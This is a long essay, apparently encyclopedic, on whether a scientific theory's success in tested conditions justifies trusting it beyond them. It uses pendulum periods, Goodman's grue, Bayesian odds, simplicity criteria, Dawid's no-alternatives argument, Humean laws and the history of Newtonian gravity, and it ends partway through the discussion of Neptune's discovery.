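# Trusting scientific theories beyond the conditions in which they were tested: the argument from theoretical limits

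## What the argument says

Scientists test a theory under some conditions and use it under many others. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, gave very accurate predictions for most of the solar system but got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. The argument from theoretical limits starts from cases like this. Its conclusion is that a theory's success under the conditions in which it has been tested gives little or no reason to trust it under other conditions. The argument's name is a convenient label that is not standard in the literature, where philosophers and physicists defend the premises separately and under other headings.

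### A pendulum at small and large swings

A simple pendulum, a weight on a light cord or rod, is enough to introduce the terms. Schoolbooks give its period, the time for one full swing there and back, as

$$T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

where $L$ is the length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The amplitude, the largest angle the pendulum makes with the vertical, does not appear. Galileo thought that it made no difference, and he was wrong, as *Plane Pendulum and Beyond by Phase Space Geometry* (2016) points out.

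The formula rests on a shortcut. The force pulling the weight back is proportional to $\sin\theta$, and the derivation puts the angle $\theta$ itself (in radians) in its place. For small angles the two are almost equal. For large ones $\sin\theta$ is noticeably smaller, so the real pull is weaker than the formula assumes and the swing takes longer. The exact period involves an integral with no elementary solution. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, compare it with several approximations, among them one that Bernoulli found in 1749:

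$$T \approx T_0\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the amplitude in radians. At 10 degrees the extra term adds about 0.2% to the period. At 90 degrees the exact period is about 18% longer than the schoolbook formula gives, and about 2% longer than Bernoulli's formula gives.

If someone times only swings of up to 5 degrees, the schoolbook formula is off by at most 0.05%. Lima and Arun estimate that a typical stopwatch measurement has an error of about 0.1%, so nothing in the data would look wrong. People can also miss the formula's error when they time wider swings. In *Teaching critical thinking* (Holmes, Wieman and Bonn, 2015), first-year university students timed a pendulum at 10 and 20 degrees, where the true periods differ by nearly 0.6%. Careful measurements would have shown the difference, but most of the students already believed that amplitude was irrelevant,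 and few reported a disagreement. Many said they wanted better data to get closer to the formula.

A regime is a range of conditions, such as amplitudes in this example, or energies, distances, speeds, masses or field strengths in others. The tested regime is the range where someone has compared the theory's predictions with measurements to a stated accuracy. For the stopwatch, that is 0 to 5 degrees at 0.1%. The domain of applicability is the regime in which the theory is in fact accurate enough, whether or not anyone has checked all of it. It therefore depends on how much error is acceptable. The schoolbook formula is accurate to within 0.1% up to 7 degrees, within 0.5% up to 16 degrees, and within 20% up to 90 degrees. Using it at 90 degrees based on the 5-degree data is extrapolation, while using it at 3 degrees after measurements at 2 and 5 is interpolation.

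Bernoulli's $\theta_0^2/16$ is a correction term, the part of a fuller theory's prediction that the older theory leaves out and that is too small to notice in the older theory's tested regime. Doubling the swing quadruples it. *Building light nuclei from neutrons, protons, and pions* has another example from school physics, the formula $mgh$ for the energy needed to raise a mass $m$ through a height $h$. Newton's law of gravity gives instead

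$$mgh\left(1-\frac{h}{R}+\frac{h^2}{R^2}-\dots\right)$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius. For a book lifted onto a shelf the first correction is less than one part in a million. At 400 kilometres, roughly the height of a space shuttle, it is about 6%. At the height of a geosynchronous satellite the series does not converge at all, and $mgh$ is too large by a factor of more than six.

A prediction can fail even when the theory holds. Predicting the period of a real pendulum also requires assuming that air drag is negligible and that the cord does not stretch. Claims like these, which a prediction needs but which are not part of the theory, are called auxiliary assumptions. They have their own limits, which may differ from the theory's. Lima and Arun hung a 0.4-kilogram lead cylinder on cotton sewing thread because nylon stretched too much at large angles, and their measured periods stayed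 close to the exact theory up to 90 degrees. In earlier experiments, air drag had caused the results to depart from the theory above 35 degrees. Something similar happened in the course that Holmes and colleagues studied. The stray resistance of the other components was negligible in one week's circuit but not in the next week's, so a graph that should have passed through the origin missed it.

### Accuracy, completeness and truth

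A theory can make accurate predictions where people have tested it, be complete (leaving out nothing that matters elsewhere), or be true, and these three properties are easy to confuse. The pendulum formula at 5 degrees is accurate but incomplete. The standard theory of liquids and gases, which treats them as continuous fluids, is accurate but not true. John Norton's *Small-r realism* (2026), a chapter by a philosopher of science, calls this theory very well supported by experience, yet fluids consist of molecules, so the continuity cannot be literally real. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) makes the general point that a description can fit what people observe in a region even if none of its claims about unobservable things is true. Complete theories are rarer than accurate ones. The same paper notes that no current theory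 of physics exactly fits all observable phenomena throughout the universe.

Physicists often work comfortably with effective theories, which they build to be accurate in a limited regime, whatever holds beyond it. *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025) describes effective field theories, the best-known kind, as approximate and non-fundamental, with limited domains of applicability, and adds that there is no lack of empirical support for using them.

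The argument from theoretical limits is about a theory's accuracy in conditions where nobody has tested it. Incompleteness threatens that accuracy directly, but falsehood by itself may not. An engineer can accept that water is not a continuous fluid and still trust fluid theory for a pipe of a size that nobody has built. It also doesn't help the engineer much to hear that a theory is "approximately true". Norton objects that calling a theory this implies that something is wrong with it without identifying what. A cautious Newtonian in the nineteenth century could have called Newton's theory approximately true and still had no idea where it would fail.

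In *Established Theories* (1983), Rohrlich and Hardin define an established theory as a mature one with known validity limits, and hold that these limits protect it from being falsified by its successors. The pendulum formula fits this account very well. But we know that formula's limits from a fuller theory, and for a theory at the frontier there may be no fuller theory.

The physicist Sean Carroll writes in *Discover* that we do know the range of validity of some theories, such as the Standard Model of particle physics. He then restates this more carefully, saying that we know where we have tested the theory and where we can be confident of it. Those could be two different regimes. Carroll is confident of the Standard Model for the particles and interactions of everyday life, and he may well be right, but the dispute is about how far testing in one regime justifies confidence in another.

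### The four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Scientists know of a theory's success only in its tested regime.
2. Tied rivals, meaning theories that make the same predictions throughout that regime and different ones outside it, would have succeeded there equally.
3. Past theories with similar success failed outside their tested regimes.
4. So success in the tested regime does not license confidence outside it.

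Step 1 assumes that somebody can say where the tested regime ends. In *Spacetime emergence*, Schneider (2024) examines a view of this regime for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. On this view, a theory's successful applications mark out a "familiar" regime, within which the theory captures everything relevant about the known behaviour. He argues that this is useful only if one can specify something about the regime's boundary. For a pendulum, the boundary is an angle. The boundary is harder to identify when nobody yet knows which quantity matters. An experimenter who varied only the length of the cord, for example, might never record the angle. New experiments and observations affect this step by extending the tested regime or finding where the theory fails.

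For step 2, take the true formula for the pendulum and invent a rival in which the sign of Bernoulli's correction is reversed, so that wide swings are quicker than narrow ones. For a pendulum one metre long the periods in seconds are:

| Amplitude | Schoolbook formula | True period | Invented rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.006 | 2.007 | 2.005 |
| 10° | 2.006 | 2.010 | 2.002 |
| 20° | 2.006 | 2.021 | 1.991 |
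| 90° | 2.006 | 2.368 | 1.697 |

A stopwatch with an error of 0.1% cannot distinguish the three formulas at 5 degrees, but at 90 degrees they disagree by up to two thirds of a second. The 5-degree data alone therefore do not even settle whether the period rises or falls with amplitude. It seems right to object that mechanics rules out the invented formula and that nobody has any reason to believe it, but this objection relies on something besides the fit to the 5-degree data. Step 2 depends on how much a rival formula deserves to be believed merely because it fits the data, which is a question for logic and probability theory.

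Step 3 is a historical claim. Rovelli, in *Aristotle's Physics* (2013), offers an old example. He argues that Aristotle's physics of motion is a correct approximation for bodies moving through a fluid such as air or water. Aristotle also deduced that a body falling in a void would reach infinite speed, and Rovelli says this extrapolated outside the theory's domain. It is doubtful that Aristotle's success was "similar" to that of modern physics, so a defender of step 3 needs cases more like modern physics. Step 3 also differs from a related argument, the pessimistic induction. That argument starts from the claim, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, that history is full of successful theories that scientists later found false and abandoned. It concludes that present theories are probably false. Step 3 needs wrong predictions outside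 the tested regime, and a theory can be false without making any. Individual cases can establish that such failures happen, but finding out how often requires a count of the historical record that includes the extrapolations that held.

### How strong the conclusion is

Step 4 could mean at least three things, and people who accept one version may well reject another.

The strongest version of the argument is that a theory's success under tested conditions gives no reason at all to trust it beyond them. Something like this follows from the view of the philosopher Karl Popper, whose reasoning Norton reconstructs in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that any inference from past experience presupposes that the future will resemble the past, which experience cannot establish without circularity. Popper accepted this criticism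 and concluded that evidence never supports a theory inductively. Calling a theory "corroborated" means only that it has survived severe tests. But if Hume's criticism removes the justification for using the pendulum formula at 90 degrees, it also removes the justification for using it at 3 degrees, or at 5 degrees tomorrow. An argument against extrapolation in particular therefore needs a reason that does not also rule out interpolation.

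A second version of the argument is that we have less reason to trust a theory the further we take it from the conditions in which it was tested. John Stuart Mill defended this view in the nineteenth century in *Of the Extension of Derivative Laws to Adjacent Cases*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*. He argued that we can be practically certain the sun will rise tomorrow because nothing has perceptibly disturbed the causes of sunrise in some five thousand years, and a cause too weak to notice in all that time will not become overwhelming in a day. But it might in twenty thousand years, so the inference gets weaker the further ahead it reaches, until it is worthless.

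This is sensible, and correction terms often behave this way. But it needs a measure of distance, and the right measure is not always obvious beforehand. A kilometre of height, though a long way for a person, makes almost no difference to the accuracy of $mgh$, because the error depends on the ratio of the height to the Earth's radius. The decline is also not always gradual. Lima and Arun mention that a bob on a flexible cord soon leaves its circular path if it is released from above 90 degrees. A small change in the release angle, from 85 to 95 degrees, therefore takes the pendulum entirely outside the theory's range, which would not happen with a rigid rod.

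Cases like that favour the third version, which says that whether we can trust a theory beyond its tested conditions depends on the particular theory and the particular extension. Mill himself partly accepts this. He says that because we know what causes day and night, we can infer that they alternate on every body in the solar system except the sun. If we knew the alternation only as an observed regularity, we could not extend it beyond the orbits of the Earth and the moon. Knowing the causes can also limit how far we extend a regularity. A bedridden man who had only heard Niagara might expect the sound to last for ever, but would reconsider on learning that the water is wearing away the rock.

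The same applies to the pendulum. Someone who has only the schoolbook formula and data from 5-degree swings has little basis for predicting the period at 90 degrees. But if they also know that the derivation replaced $\sin\theta$ by $\theta$, they can see roughly where the formula will fail and calculate the right answer without timing any wide swings. *Simple Pendulum Revisited* reports that Nelson and Olsson used a simple pendulum with eight or nine correction terms to measure $g$ to one part in ten thousand. Their confidence rested on mechanics as a whole, which has been tested over a much wider, though still limited, range of conditions than one classroom experiment.

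On this third reading, a theory's internal structure is itself evidence, because it may indicate where to expect failure. Experiments on substitute systems, such as laboratory models of things out of reach, also count if the substitute shares the features on which the prediction depends. Norton takes this kind of position on current physics in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025). He holds that general relativity deserves great confidence in most settings where gravity matters, as does quantum theory at the scale of ordinary molecules. That confidence should fall as physicists approach the conditions where they expect each theory to break down, which are very small scales for general relativity and very intense gravitational fields for quantum theory. The decline depends on closeness to the expected point of failure rather than distance from the last measurement. Even well-judged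 confidence does not settle whether to act on a prediction, because that also depends on the consequences of a mistake, which risk assessment has to address separately.

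## What logic and probability allow

The pendulum formula with the reversed sign fits the 5-degree data as well as the true formula does, but nobody would use it. Logic and probability theory can show how much of the reason for rejecting it comes from the data and how much has to come from something else.

### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

Hume's circularity problem arises even for ordinary expectations. *Laws of Physics* (Chen 2024) gives Hume's example of bread. People expect the next loaf to nourish them because all the similar-looking bread they have eaten has done so.

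Hume asked whether people may project past experience at all. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which of the many patterns in past experience they should project. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is examined before a certain future time $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Hetzroni points out in *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments* that the inferences to "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same logical form and fit the data equally well. The two conclusions imply different colors for the first new emerald examined after $t$.

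Goodman's trick works as a general recipe for tied rivals. Take any theory, choose a boundary outside the tested regime, keep the theory's predictions up to the boundary and write down anything at all beyond it. The boundary can be a date, an energy, a distance or an angle. Chen (2022), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, does this to Newton's second law, $F=ma$. His rival is the same until time $t$, and afterwards it reads

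$$F = \left(8m^9 - \tfrac{1}{7}m^5 + \pi m^3 + km^2 + m\right)a$$

No measurement made before $t$ can distinguish the two.

An appeal to the uniformity of nature doesn't exclude this rival. Chen considers several meanings of the phrase. Events are not uniform, since the core of the Sun is very unlike the Earth, yet physicists have learned about both. Requiring the same law to hold everywhere doesn't help either, because a single law covering all of space and time can consist of Newton's law up to $t$ and the polynomial afterwards.

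Another idea is to ban words like "grue", whose definitions mention a particular time. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before $t$, otherwise green) would have to mention $t$ to define "green", so which words are banned depends on which language comes first. Some real regularities also switch, as when water contracts as it cools to about 4 °C and then starts to expand. Hetzroni cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's view that a pattern's fitness for projection is a matter of degree, and that ruling out "grue" completely would be wrong.

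The switch to a different law can also occur between tested points. Each of the six planets that Newton knew covers only a narrow band of distances from the Sun, with wide gaps between the bands. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, report that Howard Stein asked Harper after a lecture on Newton what evidence Newton had against a force that obeys the inverse-square law inside those bands but departs wildly from it in the gaps. Such a force would fit the planets' motions equally well. Logic therefore doesn't favor interpolation over extrapolation, though interpolation may be safer for other reasons.

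### What a thousand successes do to the odds

Probability theory makes this exact. For a theory $T$, a rival $R$ and some evidence $E$, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

The equation says that the odds between the theories after the evidence is in equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by a factor that compares how strongly each theory predicted the evidence. If $T$ and $R$ make the same predictions throughout the tested regime, that factor is 1 for any evidence from the regime. Someone who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of $T$ still has odds of 9 to 1 after a thousand successful tests there.

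Whether two theories tie depends on how accurate the measurements are. A clock much more accurate than a stopwatch could distinguish the true pendulum formula from its reversed-sign rival even at 5 degrees. More data of the same quality can also help, if averaging reduces the error. But no amount of data helps if both theories give it the same probability.

The thousand successes can still make $T$ more probable. Suppose someone gives $T$ a probability of 9% and $R$ 1%, and leaves 90% for other theories on which each test has only an even chance of coming out as $T$ predicts. After ten successes, $T$ has 89%, $R$ has 10%, and the other theories have less than 1% between them. By removing competitors that predicted something else, the successes have made it far more probable that $T$ is right everywhere, including where nobody has tested it. But the probability of $T$ can never go above 90%,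 because $R$ passes every test that $T$ passes.

So step 2 does not imply the strongest version of step 4, that success in the tested regime gives no reason at all for confidence outside it. Step 2 does imply a ceiling on the probability of $T$, which depends entirely on the initial odds of $T$ against $R$. The ceiling is 90% if those odds are 9 to 1 and 50% if they are even.

We cannot give all the rival theories the same positive probability. There are infinitely many of them and at most one can be true, so the total would exceed 1. Any consistent assignment must therefore favour some theories over others, but the mathematics does not determine which.

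### Twenty decades of scale

The starting odds matter just as much when the question is where a theory will fail. A decade of scale is a factor of ten, so twenty decades of length would run from the size of a proton to about a hundred kilometres. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to a theory never failing in a range of twenty decades. They spread the other 0.5 evenly over the decades in which it might first fail, which makes 0.025 for each. The theory then succeeds throughout the first ten decades.

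The hypotheses that put the failure in one of those ten decades are now out, and they had a total probability of 0.25. The remaining 0.75 has to be scaled up to 1. The probability of failure in the next decade is

$$\frac{0.025}{0.5+10\times 0.025}\approx 0.03$$

and the probability of failure somewhere in the remaining ten decades is $0.25/0.75$, or about 0.33.

Before any testing, the probability that the theory would first fail in one of the last ten decades was 0.25. Ten decades of success have raised it to 0.33, and have raised the probability that the theory never fails from 0.5 to 0.67. The odds between these two hypotheses are still 2 to 1, because both predicted success in the first ten decades. The odds between $T$ and $R$ were unchanged for the same reason.

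Other starting probabilities give very different answers after the same ten successes:

| Starting probabilities | Failure in the next decade | Failure in the remaining ten |
|---|---|---|
| "Never fails" 0.9, the rest spread evenly | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| "Never fails" 0.5, the rest spread evenly | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| "Never fails" 0.1, the rest spread evenly | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| "Never fails" 0, all spread evenly | 0.10 | 1 |
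| "Never fails" 0.5, the eleventh decade 0.25, the rest spread evenly | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The last row describes someone with a particular reason to expect trouble in the eleventh decade. The risk of failure they assign to the next step is almost nine times that assigned by the person in the second row, although both started by giving "never fails" the same chance and have seen the same data.

Spreading the 0.5 evenly still requires a choice between decades and units, and both are consistent with probability theory. If the range runs from 1 to $10^{20}$ units, spreading the 0.5 evenly over units puts nine tenths of it in the last decade. After ten decades of success, the probability of failure in the next decade is then less than one in a billion.

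When the spread is even over decades, the results look like Mill's view that trust should decline with distance. One more decade is fairly safe, and ten more are risky. When failure is expected at a definite point, as in the last row, trust drops at that point. This matches the version of the argument that considers the particular theory and the particular extension. Bayes' rule is compatible with both, so the choice between them must depend on what people know about the theory and its subject.

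### What simplicity can and cannot do

An obvious reason to prefer "green" to "grue" is that it is simpler. In one setting, statisticians can prove that a preference for simplicity pays. A model with many adjustable parameters can follow the random errors in a set of data as well as the underlying pattern, and it will then do worse on new data than a plainer model. This is overfitting. The Akaike information criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, corrects for it with a score,

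$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2k$$

where $L$ is the probability the model gives to the data when its parameters have their best-fitting values, and $k$ is the number of parameters. The model with the lowest score wins. Each extra parameter therefore has to improve the fit by enough to pay for itself. Under certain conditions the score is, on average, a correct guide to how well the fitted model will predict new data.

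Akaike's explanation requires the new data to come from a repetition of the same experiment. Forster, in *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science*, therefore limits it to interpolative accuracy, which he separates from accuracy in extrapolation. Moll, Steel and Montgomery make a similar point about ecology in *AIC and the challenge of complexity*. Akaike's criterion assumes that the same probability distribution generates the data used for fitting and the data to be predicted, and they argue that forecasts of complex systems are unlikely to meet this condition.

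Myrvold and Harper show how badly a curve that fits well inside the tested range can fail outside it. They generate 100 data points with $x$ between −1 and 1, scattered around the bell-shaped curve $10e^{-x^2}$, and fit them with a sum of sines and cosines. Five terms tend to give a good fit, and adding more leads to overfitting. Inside the interval, the fitted curve is close to the true one. But the sines and cosines they use all repeat every two units, so the fitted curve does too. At $x=2$ it returns to its value at $x=0$, about 10, while the true curve has fallen to about 0.2. A criterion based only on accuracy inside the interval cannot detect this error.

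They also fit a fourth-degree polynomial to the distances and periods of the six planets. If further data came only from the same planets, the polynomial would predict them better than Kepler's law, which makes the period proportional to the distance to the power 3/2, because the polynomial is closer to the actual values. A fifth-degree polynomial can pass through all six points exactly. At 7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, between Jupiter and Saturn, it gives a period of 19.2 years, where Kepler's law gives 18.5. For Uranus, at 19.2 times the Earth's distance, it gives about minus 620 years. Uranus's actual period is 84 years, which agrees with Kepler's law.

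Chen notes that the Akaike criterion was designed for theories whose predictions differ, so it cannot break a tie. He concludes that a preference for simple laws is a basic principle of reasoning with nothing deeper to justify it. He argues that science cannot do without induction and that Hume showed induction cannot be justified without circularity, so people have to start from some assumption. Simplicity is a better starting assumption than uniformity because it counts heavily against the law that switches to a ninth-degree polynomial at $t$, but leaves room for laws that change over time in a simple way, such as $F = ma/(t+k)$.

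Unexplored conditions need not resemble explored ones. Chen imagines a world in which matter is arranged like the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure produced by repeating the operation $z^2+c$. Each new magnification reveals shapes that nobody has seen before, but the inhabitants could still work out the whole from a part by finding the rule.

A principle that favours simpler claims needs careful wording. "Newton's law holds in the solar system" cannot be less probable than "Newton's law holds everywhere", because it is true whenever the wider claim is. Yet the wider claim may well be simpler, since it has no boundary to specify. So simpler claims are not always more likely to be true. Chen says instead that the simpler claim is more likely to be a law of nature. This removes the contradiction, because the bounded claim may be true without being a law. The bounded claim is still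 at least as probable as the wider one, so someone who needs predictions only for the solar system has no reason to assume the law holds elsewhere.

Not everyone accepts this appeal to simplicity. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) objects that there are no clear measures of simplicity or elegance, and that linking them to a theory's success is dogmatic unless some observation of the world supports the link. Chen grants that simplicity is vague but thinks the clear cases are enough, and the switching law is a clear case. This reply answers the first objection better than the second. Similar cases that matter in practice are also less clear. A correction term usually makes a law slightly more complicated, and a strong enough preference for simplicity would have counted against Bernoulli's correction to the pendulum formula.

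### Facts that license an inference

Norton rejects a universal principle of simplicity. In his view, scientists who appeal to simplicity are relying on background facts about their subject, which differ from case to case. This is part of his material theory of induction, which holds that facts about a domain justify the inductive inferences within it, and that no general rule of inference justifies them in every domain.

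One of his examples compares the melting points of bismuth and wax. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, and a chemist can infer that the others do too. The same form of inference would be unjustified for wax, even though some samples of it melt at 91 °C. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" names many different mixtures. The same approach resolves the "grue" problem without a theory of which words are suitable for induction. Emeralds are green because they contain traces of chromium or vanadium, and nothing known about these metals connects their effect on light with the date when someone first looks at the emerald.

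Stein's question about the gaps between the planets gets a similar answer from Myrvold and Harper. A planet's distance and period give its acceleration towards the Sun. If the Sun is surrounded by a single inverse-square field, each planet's acceleration can be converted into the acceleration that any body would have at some other distance. Myrvold and Harper do this for a point 7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, where there is no planet. The six results, in astronomical units per year squared, are:

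| Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8060 | 0.8055 | 0.8057 | 0.8060 | 0.8069 | 0.8120 |

On this account, the planets supply six measurements of one physical quantity, the strength of the Sun's field, which agree to within 1%, and belief in that quantity justifies applying the law between the planets' orbits and beyond Saturn. The coefficients of the polynomial do not measure any such quantity. Forster (2006), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, likewise argues that the Akaike score leaves something out, and looks for it in the agreement of independent measurements.

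This is persuasive, but Bayes' rule still applies. Stein's rival force predicts the same six numbers, so their agreement cannot lower its odds against Newton's law. The agreement does rule out nearly every other member of the rival's family. Suppose the force in each planet's band had its own strength, with a hundred equally likely values. The chance that five bands would match the sixth is then one in ten billion. If the whole family began with a probability of one half, a rival that matches all six numbers began with a tiny share of it. Its low odds therefore come from treating it the same as the other, equally arbitrary members of the family. Giving it a large share at the start would be odd, but would break no rule of probability.

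The standard objection to Norton's theory is that background facts need support too. Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element share their properties, and that induction needed a further fact to justify it, and so on. Norton replies that inductive support has no bottom layer and that well-established facts support one another, like the stones of an arch. This seems a fair description of mature science. In chemistry, it would be hard to find a fact about melting points that depends on only one line of evidence.

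The objection has more force at the edge of what people have tested. A fact licenses an extrapolation only if it also holds in the new conditions, which are the ones people know least about. For example, the rule that samples of an element share a melting point assumes a fixed pressure, but a chemist who had only worked at sea level might not think to state that assumption. Physicists sometimes have facts that bear directly on whether an extrapolation will hold. Effective theories, for instance, can indicate the scale at which neglected effects should start to show. Where no such facts exist, Norton's theory correctly implies that the extrapolation has no licence.

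### When nobody can find an alternative

Scientists often trust a theory partly because they have looked hard for an alternative and found none. Dawid tries to show that this failure is evidence for the theory. He is mainly interested in theories that nobody can yet test, such as string theory, but his starting point applies to all extrapolation. He calls a theory viable in a regime if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect there, whether or not anyone has. If unlimited numbers of reasonable theories fit the existing data but made different predictions in the next regime, scientists would have no reason to expect the one they happened to think of to be viable there. Anyone who trusts that theory's predictions in the next regime is therefore assuming that few such alternatives exist.

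The data that support the theory can't support this assumption, since they would support the alternatives too. Dawid looks instead to evidence about the course of research. His no-alternatives argument starts from scientists' long and unsuccessful search for another solution to the same problem. We would expect the search to fail if few alternatives exist, so its failure raises the probability that few do, and with it the probability that the theory is viable.

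The obvious weakness is that the searchers may not have been clever enough. An illustration shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the probability of there being no alternative is 0.2 at the start, and that if one does exist, scientists will miss it with probability $m$. After a failed search, the probability that there is none is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\,m}$$

This comes to 0.71 if scientists miss one alternative in ten, but to 0.22 if they miss nine in ten, in which case they have learned almost nothing from the search.

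Dawid uses a second argument, the meta-inductive one, to deal with this. If earlier theories in the field that also had no known alternatives usually held up when experimenters tested them, then scientists in that field have probably not missed many alternatives. Neither argument is very strong alone. A failed search may reflect poor searching, and a good record is relevant only if the new theory resembles the old ones, but each argument helps to make up for the other's weakness. Dawid adds a third consideration, that a theory sometimes explains things it was not designed to explain, which would be surprising if the problems were few and the possible theories many. His best example of the combined effect is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles acquire mass. Physicists trusted it almost unanimously before they discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. He does not claim that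 such reasoning is ever conclusive, and says that no theory in any science has been conclusively confirmed without direct testing.

The main objection concerns theories that nobody has yet conceived. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their successors later accepted, which amounts to saying that $m$ is high. Dawid has to reply that $m$ varies from field to field and is low in some, a claim about frequencies that only a count of cases can settle.

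Some difficulties would remain whatever the count. Goodman's recipe produces unlimited alternatives to every theory, so "no alternatives" must mean "no alternatives worth taking seriously". Dawid's arguments therefore apply only after someone has rejected the grue-like rivals on other grounds. The meta-inductive argument also has its own Goodman problem, as Hetzroni points out for lessons from past science generally. A successful theory can be classed by its mathematics, its guiding principles or the way its inventors used evidence, and different classes can support different conclusions about the next theory. Dawid concedes that string theory may be so much harder than its predecessors that physicists are worse at surveying the possibilities, in which case the good record of past theories would come from outside the relevant regime.

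### What laws would have to be

All of these proposals presuppose that there is something for a theory to be right about in conditions nobody has ever produced. The Humean view of laws, which many philosophers hold, puts even this in question. Humeans, named for Hume, who doubted necessary connections, think a law only summarizes what happens. In David Lewis's version, the best known, the laws are the statements that best combine simplicity with information about everything that occurs anywhere in space and time. Humeans think nothing makes events conform to these laws. Their opponents hold that laws govern events, or at least constrain what is possible.

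Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, argue that experiments make no sense on the Humean view. Experimenters create conditions that have never existed to see whether a regularity extends to them. Before 1820, researchers looking for a link between electricity and magnetism had placed a compass needle at right angles to a wire, switched on the current and seen nothing. Hans Christian Ørsted placed the needle parallel to the wire, and it turned. Dewar and Weatherall say such work makes sense only if we suppose there was already a fact about what the needle would do.

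One thought experiment describes a world with three kinds of particle, called rock, paper and scissor. Paper has always destroyed rock when they met, and scissor has always destroyed paper, but by chance rock and scissor have never met. A physicist called Lucy prepares to bring them together, but she gives up science before running the experiment. Nobody ever takes her place, so rock and scissor never meet. If laws only summarise what happens, there may be no law about how rock and scissor interact, and so nothing for Lucy to have found out, even though it is natural to think she missed a discovery.

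A Humean can answer that the laws for the other particles might fit into a scheme that also covers rock and scissor. Dewar and Weatherall reply that the law would then hold because of events that have already taken place, which makes it hard to say why Lucy should run the experiment. This reply seems weaker than the original example, because Lucy doesn't know the complete list of events, past and future, and her result would be evidence about which laws summarise them best.

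Dewar and Weatherall's objection about extrapolation is more serious. The best summary of events near the Earth during human history need not resemble the best summary of everything. All scientists face Hume's problem of induction, but Humeans go further and deny that anything in the world ties one region to another. Dewar and Weatherall compare this to knowing that a coin's tosses are independent, so that a hundred heads in a row are no reason to expect another.

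The best Humean reply uses an argument from Chen, who is not a Humean. Chen points out that both sides have to assume that laws are simple. A governing law could be extremely complicated, or could change at time $t$, so people who believe in governing laws must assume that the true law is simple. Humeans, who think laws summarise events, must assume that the complete pattern of events has a simple summary, since it could be too messy to have one. Both assumptions go beyond the finite evidence, and Chen thinks both sides are equally entitled to make them.

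After a hundred heads in a row, the probability of another is one half for someone who knows that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, but 101/102 for someone who initially regarded every degree of bias as equally likely. No toss influences another in either case. The probabilities differ because the initial distributions of belief differ. A Humean who holds that any arrangement of events is possible need not treat all arrangements as equally probable, or distant regions as independent. Dewar and Weatherall would probably answer that such expectations are unmotivated if nothing in the world grounds them. That objection is reasonable, but much the same one applies to the preference for simple governing laws.

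In place of the Humean view, Dewar and Weatherall propose two conditions that any account of laws should meet. First, regularities in different regions of space and time must be expressions of the same system, so that what holds here can be evidence for what holds in another galaxy. Second, there must be a fact about what would happen if someone made a small local change, even if nobody makes it. Under these conditions, Lucy's question would have an answer, and astronomers could apply laboratory physics to distant stars.

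These conditions are less help with a new regime. A law could be the same in every galaxy and settle the outcome of every possible experiment, yet still take a different form above some energy that nobody has reached. There would be a fact about what happens there, and present theories could be wrong about it. Dewar and Weatherall do not claim to have proved even the first condition. They defend it by pointing out that regularities found in some places and times have so far held in others.

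## Accurate theories that failed outside their tested regime

Some respected theories have had a serious rival that matched them wherever anyone had checked, disagreed with them elsewhere and turned out to be right. These rivals were unlike a law of motion that switches to a ninth-degree polynomial at time $t$, which nobody takes seriously. Four cases from physics, settled between 1900 and 1957, show how good the earlier evidence was, how large the eventual failure was, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

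### Uranus, Mercury and the Moon

In *Closing the Loop*, a study of how astronomers tested Newton's theory of gravity, George Smith judges that by 1887, two centuries after Newton published the theory, no scientific theory had been tested more extensively or more stringently. Calculated positions of the planets agreed with observed ones to within 2 or 3 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), about a hundred times better than astronomers could do with Kepler's rules alone.

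Smith finds only one short period in three centuries, the decades after 1788, without a widely recognised discrepancy between Newton's theory and observation. Astronomers reasonably did not treat these discrepancies as refutations. The theory gives the gravitational force between any two bodies, but it does not specify which bodies are in the solar system or whether other forces act there. To calculate a planet's orbit, astronomers have to add the auxiliary assumption that they have accounted for every force on the planet, and that assumption may be wrong.

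William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and over the next few decades the planet drifted away from its calculated path, even after astronomers had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. By the mid-1840s the gap was 120 arcseconds. One suggestion was that the inverse-square law stopped being exact beyond Saturn, which was reasonable because nobody had tested it at that distance. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently kept the law and assumed an unseen planet, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to the position Le Verrier had sent him. The two calculations were less accurate than the discovery suggests. Both men gave the new planet far too much mass and a clearly elongated orbit, though its real orbit is almost circular. The position came out right mainly because the observations happened to fall on either side of 1821, when Uranus overtook Neptune.

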